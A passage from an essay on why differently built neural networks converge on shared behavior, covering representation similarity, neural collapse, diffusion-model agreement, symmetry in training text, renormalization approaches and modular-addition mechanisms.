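You and colleagues then asked how much of the agreement remains when the distances must also match. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log(*a*/*b*)|/*t*), where *a* and *b* are the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling. A smaller *t* makes the test stricter.

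| *t* | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Nearest-neighbor score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test will lower the scores. The rise with model size also flattened, both locally and globally, which is more informative. But the table gives no obvious threshold for deciding which distances agree. Someone who wants to explain why networks share "distances" first needs to say how closely those distances match.

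Even the neighborhoods depend on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept *k* at 10 and searched for each model's neighbors in larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score was 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, held steady as the collections grew. With few pictures, a car's neighbor may be another car in both models because nothing closer is available. With millions, the neighbor can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

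When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection by taking the nearest 1 percent, the agreement remained stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. The rise in agreement with more capable language models also leveled off for recent models. If *F* is only that both kinds of model group cars with cars and churches with churches, the class question may have a simple answer, because captions usually mention what is in the picture. Explaining why pictures and text lead to one model of reality would mean explaining something that these measurements don't show.

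### From shared behavior to common features

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat universality as one of five signs that such a theory is coming. They divide the evidence into three parts.

Part of the claimed agreement is in performance. Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when they have the same computing power, amount of data and training recipe. The agreement among diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, is more striking because two models with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that the architectures share inductive biases, meaning preferences for some ways of generalizing over others. As a partial reason, they add that researchers have accurately predicted the behavior of diffusion models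 by assuming a preference for local structure and an ability to adapt to geometric shapes.

Another part is about data. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method can generalize on arbitrary data, so the datasets on which networks succeed must have something in common. Simon and colleagues mention that images and sounds have structure at many scales, and that word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. Here the class *K* consists of datasets, not networks. The theorem shows only that some helpful regularity exists, not which one networks use.

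The remaining part is about representations. Simon and colleagues cite similarities across random starts, widths, architectures, training sets, objectives and modalities, including those reported by Huh and colleagues, and in some cases similarities between individual neurons. These reports describe the similarities without explaining them. For a few simplified networks, Simon and colleagues also cite mathematical derivations, which do offer reasons. They caution that nobody knows all the conditions under which representations converge, and that the finding depends on how similarity is measured, as Gröger and colleagues showed.

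They conclude that if the mechanisms large models learn are universal, the shared behavior "should depend primarily on the features common to all such systems", and a description of it should be simpler than a description of any one model. A footnote compares this to the renormalization group.

If *F* stays the same throughout *K* while the details in *D* vary freely, then varying *D* does not change *F* within *K*. This part of the inference is sound almost by definition, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion.

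The argument needs the premise that the agreement isn't a coincidence, which is easy to grant when hundreds of networks match precisely. It also needs the premise that *F* depends on the same things in each network. The children in the reading example all had eyes and knew an alphabet, and their reading depended on both. But it would be odd to say their reading depended *primarily* on those, since each child had learned in a different way. The same could be true of networks that do the same task by different internal means.

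A further premise is that the agreement doesn't come from how the networks were selected for *K*. Researchers compare networks that somebody thought good enough to release, so the networks may agree because they all had to pass some test, like the school's reading test, rather than because they share a feature that produces the behavior in each of them.

The step to a *simpler* description also requires the premise that the common features are simple, which is the least secure of the four premises. If a set of language models agree because they learned from the same text, then the common feature is the text. The largest of the original LLaMA models has 65 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, so a description of the common feature could be much longer than a description of the model. Simon and colleagues partly anticipate this when they write that the study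 of networks may turn out to be a study of the structure of data. But they need that structure to be compact, and they list a theory of natural data among the problems still to solve. In physics, the renormalization group calculation shows which few features survive, but the comparison with physics doesn't provide such a calculation for networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two conjectures that "universality" can refer to. One, universality of *learned* concepts, is that all neural systems develop the same concepts and mechanisms at sufficient scale. They add that this may hold only for systems with a shared environment, training distribution or task. That proviso changes the class question, because without it data belongs in *D* and the explanation has to work for networks that learned from different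 data.

Universality of *learnable* concepts means that humans could understand any concept an AI system uses, given the right explanation and enough effort. This could be true even if no two networks used the same concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a closely related conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and say they offer no arguments for its truth.

Huh and colleagues offer a possible reason for convergence, adapted from an argument for scientific realism. It would be a miracle if networks predicted so well without capturing some of the true structure behind their data, and networks that all capture it will resemble one another. But two networks that both rely on snow to identify wolves also agree, and they predict well on any collection where wolves stand in snow. They have found a real regularity in how people photograph wolves, not a fact about wolves. *The Concept of Representation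 in ML* (2026) similarly objects to Huh and colleagues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that networks represent the same reality, because the networks may have picked up the same spurious correlation.

### Common origin or independent convergence

The question of why many networks agree is interesting only if the networks differ, and they often differ less than the word "architecture" suggests. Gröger et al. and You et al. compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, all of them transformers. The language models come from three families, one of which, OpenLLaMA, is an open reproduction of another. Some of the vision models are versions of CLIP, which was trained on images with their captions, so its agreement with language models is unsurprising. The Pythia models share a design and training text and differ mainly in size.

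Trained networks are linked in other ways too. Almost all large ones learn by some form of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights in training. Developers also train models on one another's outputs. In 2023, for instance, a Stanford team made Alpaca by training a LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips. Researchers may never scale up a design that runs badly on those chips, so comparisons of large networks would leave it out.

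Simon and colleagues compare universality in networks to convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins have much the same shape because both swim fast, although dolphins descend from land mammals. But species can also be alike because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor. A bat's wing, a whale's flipper and a human arm contain corresponding bones, though flying, swimming and throwing don't require the same bones.

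The bones show how biologists can distinguish common descent from convergence. A likeness in details that the function doesn't require points to common descent, much as the same misspelling in two essays suggests copying, while a likeness only in what the function requires points to convergence. Octopus and human eyes both have a lens that focuses light on a retina, but human nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while those of the octopus run behind. Common descent and convergence can also both contribute to the same trait. Both kinds of eye develop with the help of related genes from a common ancestor that had, at most, much simpler eyes.

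The equivalent of the misspelling in networks would be a shared peculiarity that doesn't help with the task, such as the same invented book title or the same wrong date. It would suggest that the networks had trained on a common text, or that one had learned from another. Not finding one would not prove that the networks were independent, because useful features can have a common origin too.

A better test would compare pairs of equally capable networks that share training data but not architecture, pairs that share architecture but not data, and pairs that share neither. If the calibrated similarity dropped to near zero whenever the data came from separate sources, shared data would be the likely explanation. If it stayed high for networks with separate data, different designs, different training methods and no outputs in common, independent convergence would be much more plausible. If the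 networks weren't equally capable, a drop in similarity might only mean that one of them was worse.

Some existing evidence comes close to parts of this test. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi on two convolutional networks, one trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trained connecting layer, and the combination worked well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. So networks can be alike without training on the same photographs. But the architectures were closely related, and both collections were pictures that people took and put online.

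Brains are a more distant comparison. Cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at particular angles, and so do units in the early layers of many vision networks. The mammals never saw the networks' training images, and no engineer designed their visual cortex. Engineers borrowed ideas from the visual cortex when they designed convolutional networks, but the edge detectors emerged in training. The case for independent convergence is therefore good for edge detection. It is weaker for similarities between language models and human brains, because the models learned from text that humans produced.

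## Theories of why trained networks agree

Simon and colleagues value universal behaviors partly because they "clarify which phenomena call for explanation." A few theories offer explanations of these behaviors. To explain why many networks share a behavior, a theory has to name features that the networks share and show that their remaining differences don't matter. It also has to apply to networks that people actually train, just as Franklin wanted abstract results about fluids tied to real fluids.

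### Neural collapse

Take a network that sorts pictures under ten labels, such as "cat" and "truck". Its last layer multiplies a list of numbers, the picture's features, by a matrix of weights to get one score per label. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho found that, late in training, these features settle into a very regular pattern, which they called neural collapse. The pattern appeared in various architectures and on many collections of images. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, describe its three parts:

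- The features of all training pictures with the same label gather at their mean.
- The means, measured from their common center, are equally long and point away from one another at equal angles.
- Each mean lines up with the weights that produce the score for its label.

Three such means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general name for the shape is a regular simplex. To find the angle, scale the *n* means to length 1 and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between any two. The means sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

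*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c* = 0, which gives *c* = −1/(*n* − 1).

For ten labels, the cosine is −0.111, an angle of about 96 degrees. A squared length can't be negative, so no other arrangement of ten directions has a lower average cosine. In this sense the simplex spreads the labels as far apart as possible.

The behavior *F* here is the shape, not its orientation. Rotating all the features together with the last layer's weights changes none of the scores, so "cat" can point in different directions in two collapsed networks. A fully collapsed network also places cats exactly as far from dogs as from trucks, so this agreement differs from the kind Huh and colleagues proposed, in which different networks place the same things close together.

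Most explanations of neural collapse use a simplified model that Dustin Mixon and colleagues introduced. It treats the features as free variables. Instead of working out which features a network can compute from a picture, one lets the features *x* of each training picture take any value and looks for the best combination of features and last-layer weights. In the version that Súkeník and colleagues use, all the feature lists have the same fixed length, and the quantity to minimize is

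average loss + (λ/2)‖*W*‖².

*W* is the last layer's weight matrix, which has a row *w*ₖ for each label, and λ sets the size of a penalty on large weights. The usual loss for a picture whose correct label is *k* is

log(1 + Σ exp(*w*ⱼ·*x* − *w*ₖ·*x*)),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels *j*. If every label has equally many pictures, a short argument gives the best solution:

1. Subtracting the average row from every row leaves the differences between scores unchanged and reduces the penalty. At the optimum, therefore, the rows sum to zero.
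2. For a given average of the wrong scores, the loss is lowest when the wrong scores are all equal. It is then log(1 + (*n* − 1) exp(−*n* *w*ₖ·*x*/(*n* − 1))), which depends only on the correct score, *w*ₖ·*x*.
3. Since the length of *x* is fixed, that score is highest when *x* points along *w*ₖ. All pictures with label *k* therefore have the same features.
4. Lengthening a row brings diminishing returns while the penalty grows with the square of the length, so it is best for all rows to be equally long.

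Rows that have equal length, sum to zero and give equal scores for the wrong classes form a regular simplex, and the features line up with them. In 2021 Zhihui Zhu and colleagues showed that the loss landscape of such a model is benign, meaning roughly that it has no local minimum worse than the global one where gradient descent could get stuck.

The shared properties in this argument are clear: a loss, a penalty on weights, a last layer that multiplies by a matrix, and equal numbers of pictures per label. But the argument can't show that the architecture is irrelevant, because the architecture doesn't appear in it. A real network has to compute its features from pixels. Moving them to the best positions may take large weights in the earlier layers, and training usually penalizes those too. Treating the features as free to take any position assumes that this penalty makes no difference. Batterman's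 complaint about the field-theoretic method, that it takes universality for granted, seems more justified here than it was in physics.

Súkeník and colleagues replace much of the assumption with a proof for transformers and residual networks (ResNets), which are both stacks of blocks that each add a correction to their input. They show that as the number of blocks grows, the best solutions for the whole network approach those of the free-features model.

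A one-number example shows why. Suppose a stack of *L* blocks has to turn 1 into *e*, about 2.718, and each block multiplies its input by 1 + *x*. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, *Lx*². A single block needs *x* = 1.718, which gives a sum of 2.95. Ten blocks need only *x* = 0.105 each, which gives 0.11, and a hundred blocks give about 0.01. Splitting a change into many small steps therefore makes the penalty very small. In the full proof, the blocks form one group for each training picture, and each group moves that picture's features along a smooth path to the correct corner of the simplex. The total penalty falls toward zero as the network gets deeper, whatever the pictures look like. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√*L*, so quadrupling the depth halves it.

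With a group for every picture, this construction needs at least 50,000 blocks for CIFAR10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs. The networks in the experiments had between 2 and 34 blocks, but they still tended to collapse more closely as they got deeper, on images and on film reviews. Training presumably finds solutions with fewer blocks than the one in the proof. But the theorem is about the best solutions and doesn't show that training reaches them. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies training itself, though only for shallow networks and a special kind of easily separated data.

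Part of each block in a standard transformer contains two weight matrices in a row, and this affects the result. In the one-number example, the correction is then a product of two weights. If both equal *x*, each block multiplies by 1 + *x*², so *x* has to be about 1/√*L*, and the sum of squares no longer shrinks with depth. Súkeník and colleagues still prove collapse for such networks if the penalty on the earlier layers weakens as the network gets deeper. If the penalty stays constant, they give a dataset on which the best solutions do not collapse.

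The class *K* therefore has to leave out some networks. It also leaves out language models in their main stage of training, because the same words can continue in many ways, so there is no single correct label. For the remaining networks, the theorem is a good answer to the class question, since it shows that the pictures and most of the design don't matter. But it answers few system questions. For example, it can't explain why a transformer labels a new picture of a husky "wolf", because it covers only training pictures.

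### Image generators

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the clean picture from a copy with random noise added. To make a new picture, a computer starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it in many small steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the network and the starting noise determine the result.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR10. Most were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it, and one was a transformer. For each pair of models, they generated pictures from the same 10,000 samples of noise and compared them with a copy-detection program. Even for the least similar pair, about 70 percent of the pictures passed the program's threshold for a match.

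When the training set is small, there is a simple reason for such agreement. At noise level σ, the estimate with the lowest average error for a noisy picture *x* is a weighted average of the training pictures *y*ᵢ:

estimate = Σ *y*ᵢ exp(−‖*x* − *y*ᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σ exp(−‖*x* − *y*ᵢ‖²/2σ²).

Pictures closer to *x* get more weight. This is the best possible function, so any network flexible enough to reach it will compute the same thing, whatever its design. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on few pictures came close to it. The explanation therefore identifies what the networks share (the pictures and the way of adding noise), shows why the rest is irrelevant, and fits trained networks. But it covers only networks of little use, because applying this formula repeatedly leads back to one of the training pictures.

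With more training pictures, the networks stop copying and agree less for a while. With still more, they agree again, this time on new pictures. The formula can't explain this second kind of agreement because it still predicts copies. Zhang and colleagues think the networks have all learned the true distribution from which the training pictures came. As support, they trained one model on pictures that another had generated, and 80 percent of the two models' outputs then matched. Even if they are right, that doesn't explain how such different networks find that distribution from a limited number of pictures, when copying would give a lower error in training.

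Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, look for the answer in what convolutional networks can't do. In one step, such a network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around that pixel. This is locality. The network also applies the same calculation everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output, which is translation symmetry. Kamb and Ganguli derive the best estimate possible under these two limits. For each pixel, it works as follows:

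1. Take the noisy patch around the pixel.
2. Compare it with every patch of that size from anywhere in the training pictures, and give closer patches more weight.
3. Take the weighted average of the pixels at the centers of those patches.

As the steps continue, different parts of the image approach patches from different training pictures, producing a new picture made of old patches. In the simplest example, the training set is one black picture and one white one, and the patches are 3 pixels square. The formula can then produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority color of the patch around it.

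*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to data with a fixed set of possible values and calculates how much locality reduces the number of possible patterns. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, but only 2⁹, or 512, possible patches of 3 by 3. No training set could include most of the pictures, but a modest one may well include most of the patches.

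Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the pictures. An *r*² of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training pictures | Median *r*², ResNet | Median *r*², U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90, with a modified formula |

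These are medians, so half of the pictures fit less well, but the formula still predicts individual outputs impressively well. It can therefore answer questions about why a particular system behaves as it does. For example, some of the networks trained on clothes drew pants with three legs, and the formula often produced the same three legs from the same noise. This happens because patches in the last steps are less than about 5 pixels wide, so each part of the picture turns into a leg or not regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

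The same formula also explains why different networks agree. Two convolutional networks with the same training pictures and patch sizes should draw nearly the same picture from the same noise, because nothing else about them enters the formula. One theory can explain both a single picture and the agreement because its explanation of the picture already omits nearly all the weights, much as Strevens recommends. Explaining the three-legged pants still requires the actual noise and training pictures, while explaining the agreement requires only the fact that the networks' outputs depend on nothing beyond these inputs and the patch sizes.

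The patch sizes are a weak point, because Kamb and Ganguli measured them in the trained networks instead of deriving them. If a ResNet and a U-Net have similar patch sizes, the theory doesn't explain why. The two networks also needed different formulas on faces. A pixel's estimate in the ResNet can depend on at most a 17-by-17 patch of the 32-by-32 picture, while in the U-Net it can depend on the whole picture, including the edges, which reveal where the pixel is. The U-Net fits a formula that compares each patch only with training patches from the same place, and it produces better-organized faces. The theory therefore also helps explain a disagreement between the networks, which counts in its favor.

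A more serious problem is that many image generators are not purely convolutional. Some U-Nets also contain attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of a picture. For one of these, the median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training pictures. Transformers use attention throughout, and neither of Kamb and Ganguli's limits is built into them. Yet the transformer that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed with the U-Nets. Architectural limits therefore can't fully explain that agreement, unless transformers acquire similar limits in training.

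Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, look to the data instead. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two sets of 30,000 faces that had no pictures in common. From the same noise, all four networks drew similar faces, which resembled one another more than they resembled any training picture. Wang and colleagues then calculated what the best *linear* network would draw. Such a network can use only the mean of the training pictures and their covariance, which records how pixels vary together. Along any of the main directions in which the faces vary,

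final distance from the mean = √(*v*/(*v* + *s*²)) × starting distance from the mean,

where *v* is the variance of the faces in that direction and *s* is the starting noise level. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the linear networks draw nearly the same picture, and it looks a good deal like the ones the real networks draw.

To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the pictures unevenly, so that the two sets differed in mean or variance along one direction. Networks trained on these sets agreed markedly less. This is good evidence that the shared mean and covariance affect agreement, but not that they are enough to produce it. Deep networks also use finer regularities in the data. Across pictures, closeness to the linear prediction correlated only weakly with agreement (*r* = 0.24), accounting for about 6 percent of the variation. Like the free-features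 model, the calculation also cannot show that architecture is irrelevant, because a best linear network has no architecture.

Zhang and colleagues found little such agreement in two older kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, and Wang and colleagues explain why. Those models turn a list of random numbers into a picture, and rotating the list leaves its distribution unchanged, so nothing in training determines which numbers go with which picture. In a diffusion model, the noise is in the pixels, so a bright patch of noise at the top left already slightly resembles a picture that is bright there.

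However, when Zhang and colleagues used their models to fill in missing parts of pictures, U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets but much less with transformers. The researchers suggest that the intermediate pictures in this task are unlike anything in training. If so, the shared training data would no longer determine what the networks do.

### Symmetry in the training text

Language models represent the months of the year as points around a circle and historical years as points along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace both patterns to a regularity in text. For example, how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

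Their proof concerns word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on which words occur near which. Let *M* be a table that compares how often each pair of words occurs together with how often chance would bring them together. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that such models learn the leading eigenvectors of *M*. Number the months from 0 to 11 and suppose that the entry for months *i* and *j* is *C*(*i* − *j*), which depends only on the interval between them, in either direction around the year. Then

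Σⱼ *C*(*i* − *j*) cos(2π*j*/12) = λ cos(2π*i*/12), with λ = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*d*/12),

where *d* runs over the twelve possible intervals. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine wave, with the same eigenvalue λ. These two waves give month *i* the coordinates √λ cos(2π*i*/12) and √λ sin(2π*i*/12), up to a common factor, and the twelve months lie like the hours on a clock. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues and add only ripples. Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve.

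Karkada and colleagues also deleted every entry for a pair of months from a table built from English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, although the information that seemed to produce it was gone. The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, the eigenvalues due to the seasons grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the pairs of months fill only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, deleting those entries makes almost no difference. The work therefore shows that a detail is irrelevant and explains why.

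It also suggests which differences between training texts should matter. In Australian newspapers "ski" would appear with "July", but a model trained on them should still arrange the months in a circle, because moving every season by six months does not change the intervals between them. The common feature is also simple, as Simon and colleagues' argument requires, because it is only one regularity in the text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, such as that of major and minor chords in music, which leads to the circle of fifths.

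The argument is weakest at the step from word embeddings to language models. Karkada and colleagues found that their predicted shapes agreed well with the internal activity of large language models. They inferred, but did not prove, that the geometry is largely independent of architecture. A language model represents a word differently in different sentences. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and if the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the circle of months gets rounder from layer to layer. A theory of fixed word embeddings has no layers, so it can't explain this change or show that a transformer's use of context doesn't affect the geometry.

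### Renormalization applied to networks

A trained network's error typically falls as a power of the number of training examples. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and changing the architecture often has little effect on them. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) try to treat these laws as physicists treat critical exponents.

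They start with an infinitely wide network, whose outputs follow a Gaussian process, the equivalent of a normal distribution for functions. The function that the network has to learn splits into components, or modes, which one can number from the easiest (*k* = 1) to the hardest. After *P* examples, the network has learned this fraction of mode *k*:

λₖ/(λₖ + κ/*P*).

κ measures the noise in training, and λₖ is proportional to *k*^(−1−α), where α depends on the data and the architecture. The network has learned a mode well if λₖ is much larger than κ/*P*, and has hardly learned it if λₖ is much smaller. For α = 0.2, doubling the data moves the boundary between the two 1.78 times further up the list.

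A renormalization step removes the hardest modes and rescales the rest. Peraza Coppola and colleagues use it to follow an added term of strength *U*, which can represent the effect of finite width or of a different loss. Unlike the differences between molecules in a fluid near its critical point, *U* grows with the steps, so physicists would call it relevant. But the steps stop at the boundary of what the network can learn, and more data moves that boundary closer to the starting point. With enough data, *U* grows little, and networks with different values of *U* approach the same Gaussian process.

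Convergence is slow. In their main example, the largest part of the error falls as *P*^(−1/6) and the slowest-decaying correction due to *U* falls as *P*^(−1/3), so the relative size of the correction halves only when the amount of data grows 64-fold.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that much of the physics doesn't carry over. Length is the obvious scale in physics, but networks and their data have no standard one. The term with *U* connects every mode to every other, so it isn't local, and the modes lack the translation symmetry that simplifies calculations in physics. Because the modes also form a discrete list, the growth of *U* has a range of possible exponents, which the researchers call a scaling interval, instead of a single exponent. Finally, the equations change as the steps proceed, so they have no fixed point of the usual kind apart from the Gaussian one. Water and carbon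 dioxide get their β from a fixed point of that usual kind.

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, had also removed the modes that a network can't learn, hoping to identify universality classes. They didn't rescale the remaining modes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues needed that step to sort changes into relevant and irrelevant ones.

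Their calculation shows that *U* is irrelevant, but it doesn't show the same for the architecture. Two architectures with different values of α will generally follow different scaling laws, and the theory takes α as given. If a transformer and a convolutional network have the same scaling exponent, the theory doesn't explain why. Its connection to real networks is also weak, since the main numerical checks simulate the simplified model and not the training of an ordinary deep network.

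Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to use renormalization to study networks, but they don't expect universality in a generic network. They see "no fundamental reason" why the space of possible networks should have fixed points as the space of Hamiltonians does. Even a coarse description of a network may need very many features, whereas two relevant quantities are enough to describe a fluid near its critical point. They allow for exceptions such as the infinite-width limit, where Peraza Coppola and colleagues start, so the two papers are compatible. Greenspan and colleagues add that it is unclear how close to a fixed point a network would have to be to belong to that point's universality class.

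Their doubts seem reasonable, but they concern only one way of explaining why many systems share a behavior. Súkeník and colleagues' theorem depends on depth making changes carry little penalty, and Karkada and colleagues' circle depends on a symmetry in text. Neither explanation requires different networks to flow to a common fixed point.

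## Networks that do the same task by different internal means

Researchers have analyzed some very small networks in enough detail to compare the steps that lead to their answers. The best-studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Networks that all add correctly can work alike at one level of detail and differently at a finer one, so anyone who asks why they work alike has to specify at which level of detail.

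### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, then worked out from its weights how it added. The network gives every candidate answer *c* a score and outputs the candidate with the highest one. To a good approximation, the score is a sum of waves:

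score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

The sum runs over a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, the network computes each wave in three steps:

1. It turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which places the number at an angle on a circle, and does the same with *b*.
2. It adds the two angles, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and the matching formula for the sine.
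3. For every *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

For 40 + 90, each wave reaches its maximum value of 1 at *c* = 17. Because 113 is prime, a wave with any frequency from 1 to 112 reaches 1 at no other candidate. One wave would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be very small. At frequency 14, the candidates 9 and 25 score 0.998, only about 0.0015 less than 17. At frequency 35, they score −0.990, so adding the two waves rules them out. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves have the same height, 17 scores 5 and the next-highest candidates, 1 and 33, score 2.59.

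Deleting any one of these five waves from the scores increased the network's error considerably. Deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70 percent.

Early in training, the same network got some sums right in a different way. After about 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorized the training pairs, but it got most other pairs wrong and did not yet rely on the five waves. By 14,000 passes, it was using the waves and adding nearly all pairs correctly. The early and late networks therefore gave the same answers on the roughly 3,800 training pairs by different means. Testing on new pairs reveals the difference here, but it would not distinguish two mechanisms that both work on every pair.

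### What the runs share and what the seed decides

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. One network used the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another used 40, 44 and 53, a third used 31, 45, 49 and 52, and the last used 17, 32, 42 and 51. All five networks add with three to five waves, but no frequency occurs in more than two of them.

There is a class question if the behavior *F* is adding with several waves, but not if *F* is using frequency 14, because most of the networks don't use that frequency. Why the original network uses it is a system question. Analyzing that network explained how it adds, but only the further runs showed which parts of the explanation applied to the other networks.

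The waves seem to come from the task. If *a* increases by 1, the answer moves one place around the circle, whatever *a* and *b* were. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training-data statistics that mainly drive learning have this symmetry, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others. A similar symmetry in text leads language models to represent the months on a circle. A single wave gives the correct answer only a narrow lead over other answers, and training rewards a wider lead, which favors using several waves.

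Which frequency a neuron ends up with seems to depend on its random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron's weights start as a mixture of all frequencies. These frequencies compete during training, and one that starts out strong, with its input and output waves well aligned, grows fastest and takes over. The competition explains why neurons generally end up with one frequency, but explaining why a given neuron ends up with frequency 14 requires looking at its starting weights.

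The proofs cover neurons that square their input and networks that train on every pair, but they don't extend to all simpler cases. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency.

Even the contrast between shared waves and varying frequencies depends on which networks belong to *K*. The network that He and colleagues trained had 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, which allows 11 different frequencies. It used all 11, so the seed determined only which neuron got which frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread for 1,024 neurons and a modulus of 15. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that such networks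 switch from nearly all frequencies to a handful if a layer is added or the encoding of the numbers is learned, but they don't know why.

### Beyond addition

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the comparison to other groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each operation can be undone by one in the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group. Each operation can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. A group usually has several basic sets of such matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and choosing a frequency means choosing a set.

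The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c*. The score for *c* is the sum of the numbers on the final matrix's diagonal. If *c* is correct, the operations cancel out and this sum is as large as possible.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and found signs of this algorithm every time. But the sets of matrices the networks used varied with the seed. These results support the weak universality of shared principles that Bereska and Gavves describe, but not strong universality, which holds that the same features and circuits appear in every network. Chughtai and colleagues call the choice of sets somewhat arbitrary, and conclude that taking one network apart is not enough to understand the others.

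Some of these arbitrary choices are more likely than others. In 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, most networks used two sets of matrices, typically the same two, and none used the largest set. Why such networks favor some sets is a class question about probabilities. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simple sets, but two sets with matrices of the same size turned up at quite different rates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the selection of these sets as an open problem.

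Others disputed the algorithm itself. Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on rearrangements and described them in terms of cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group, as odd and even numbers divide up the hours on a clock. McCracken and colleagues treat this as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. However, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits later work by Wilson Wu and colleagues with unifying the two descriptions. If so, part of the disagreement was only about how to describe the networks.

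### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers had a similar dispute about modular addition itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the angle-adding algorithm the Clock and reported that some transformers use a different one, which they named the Pizza.

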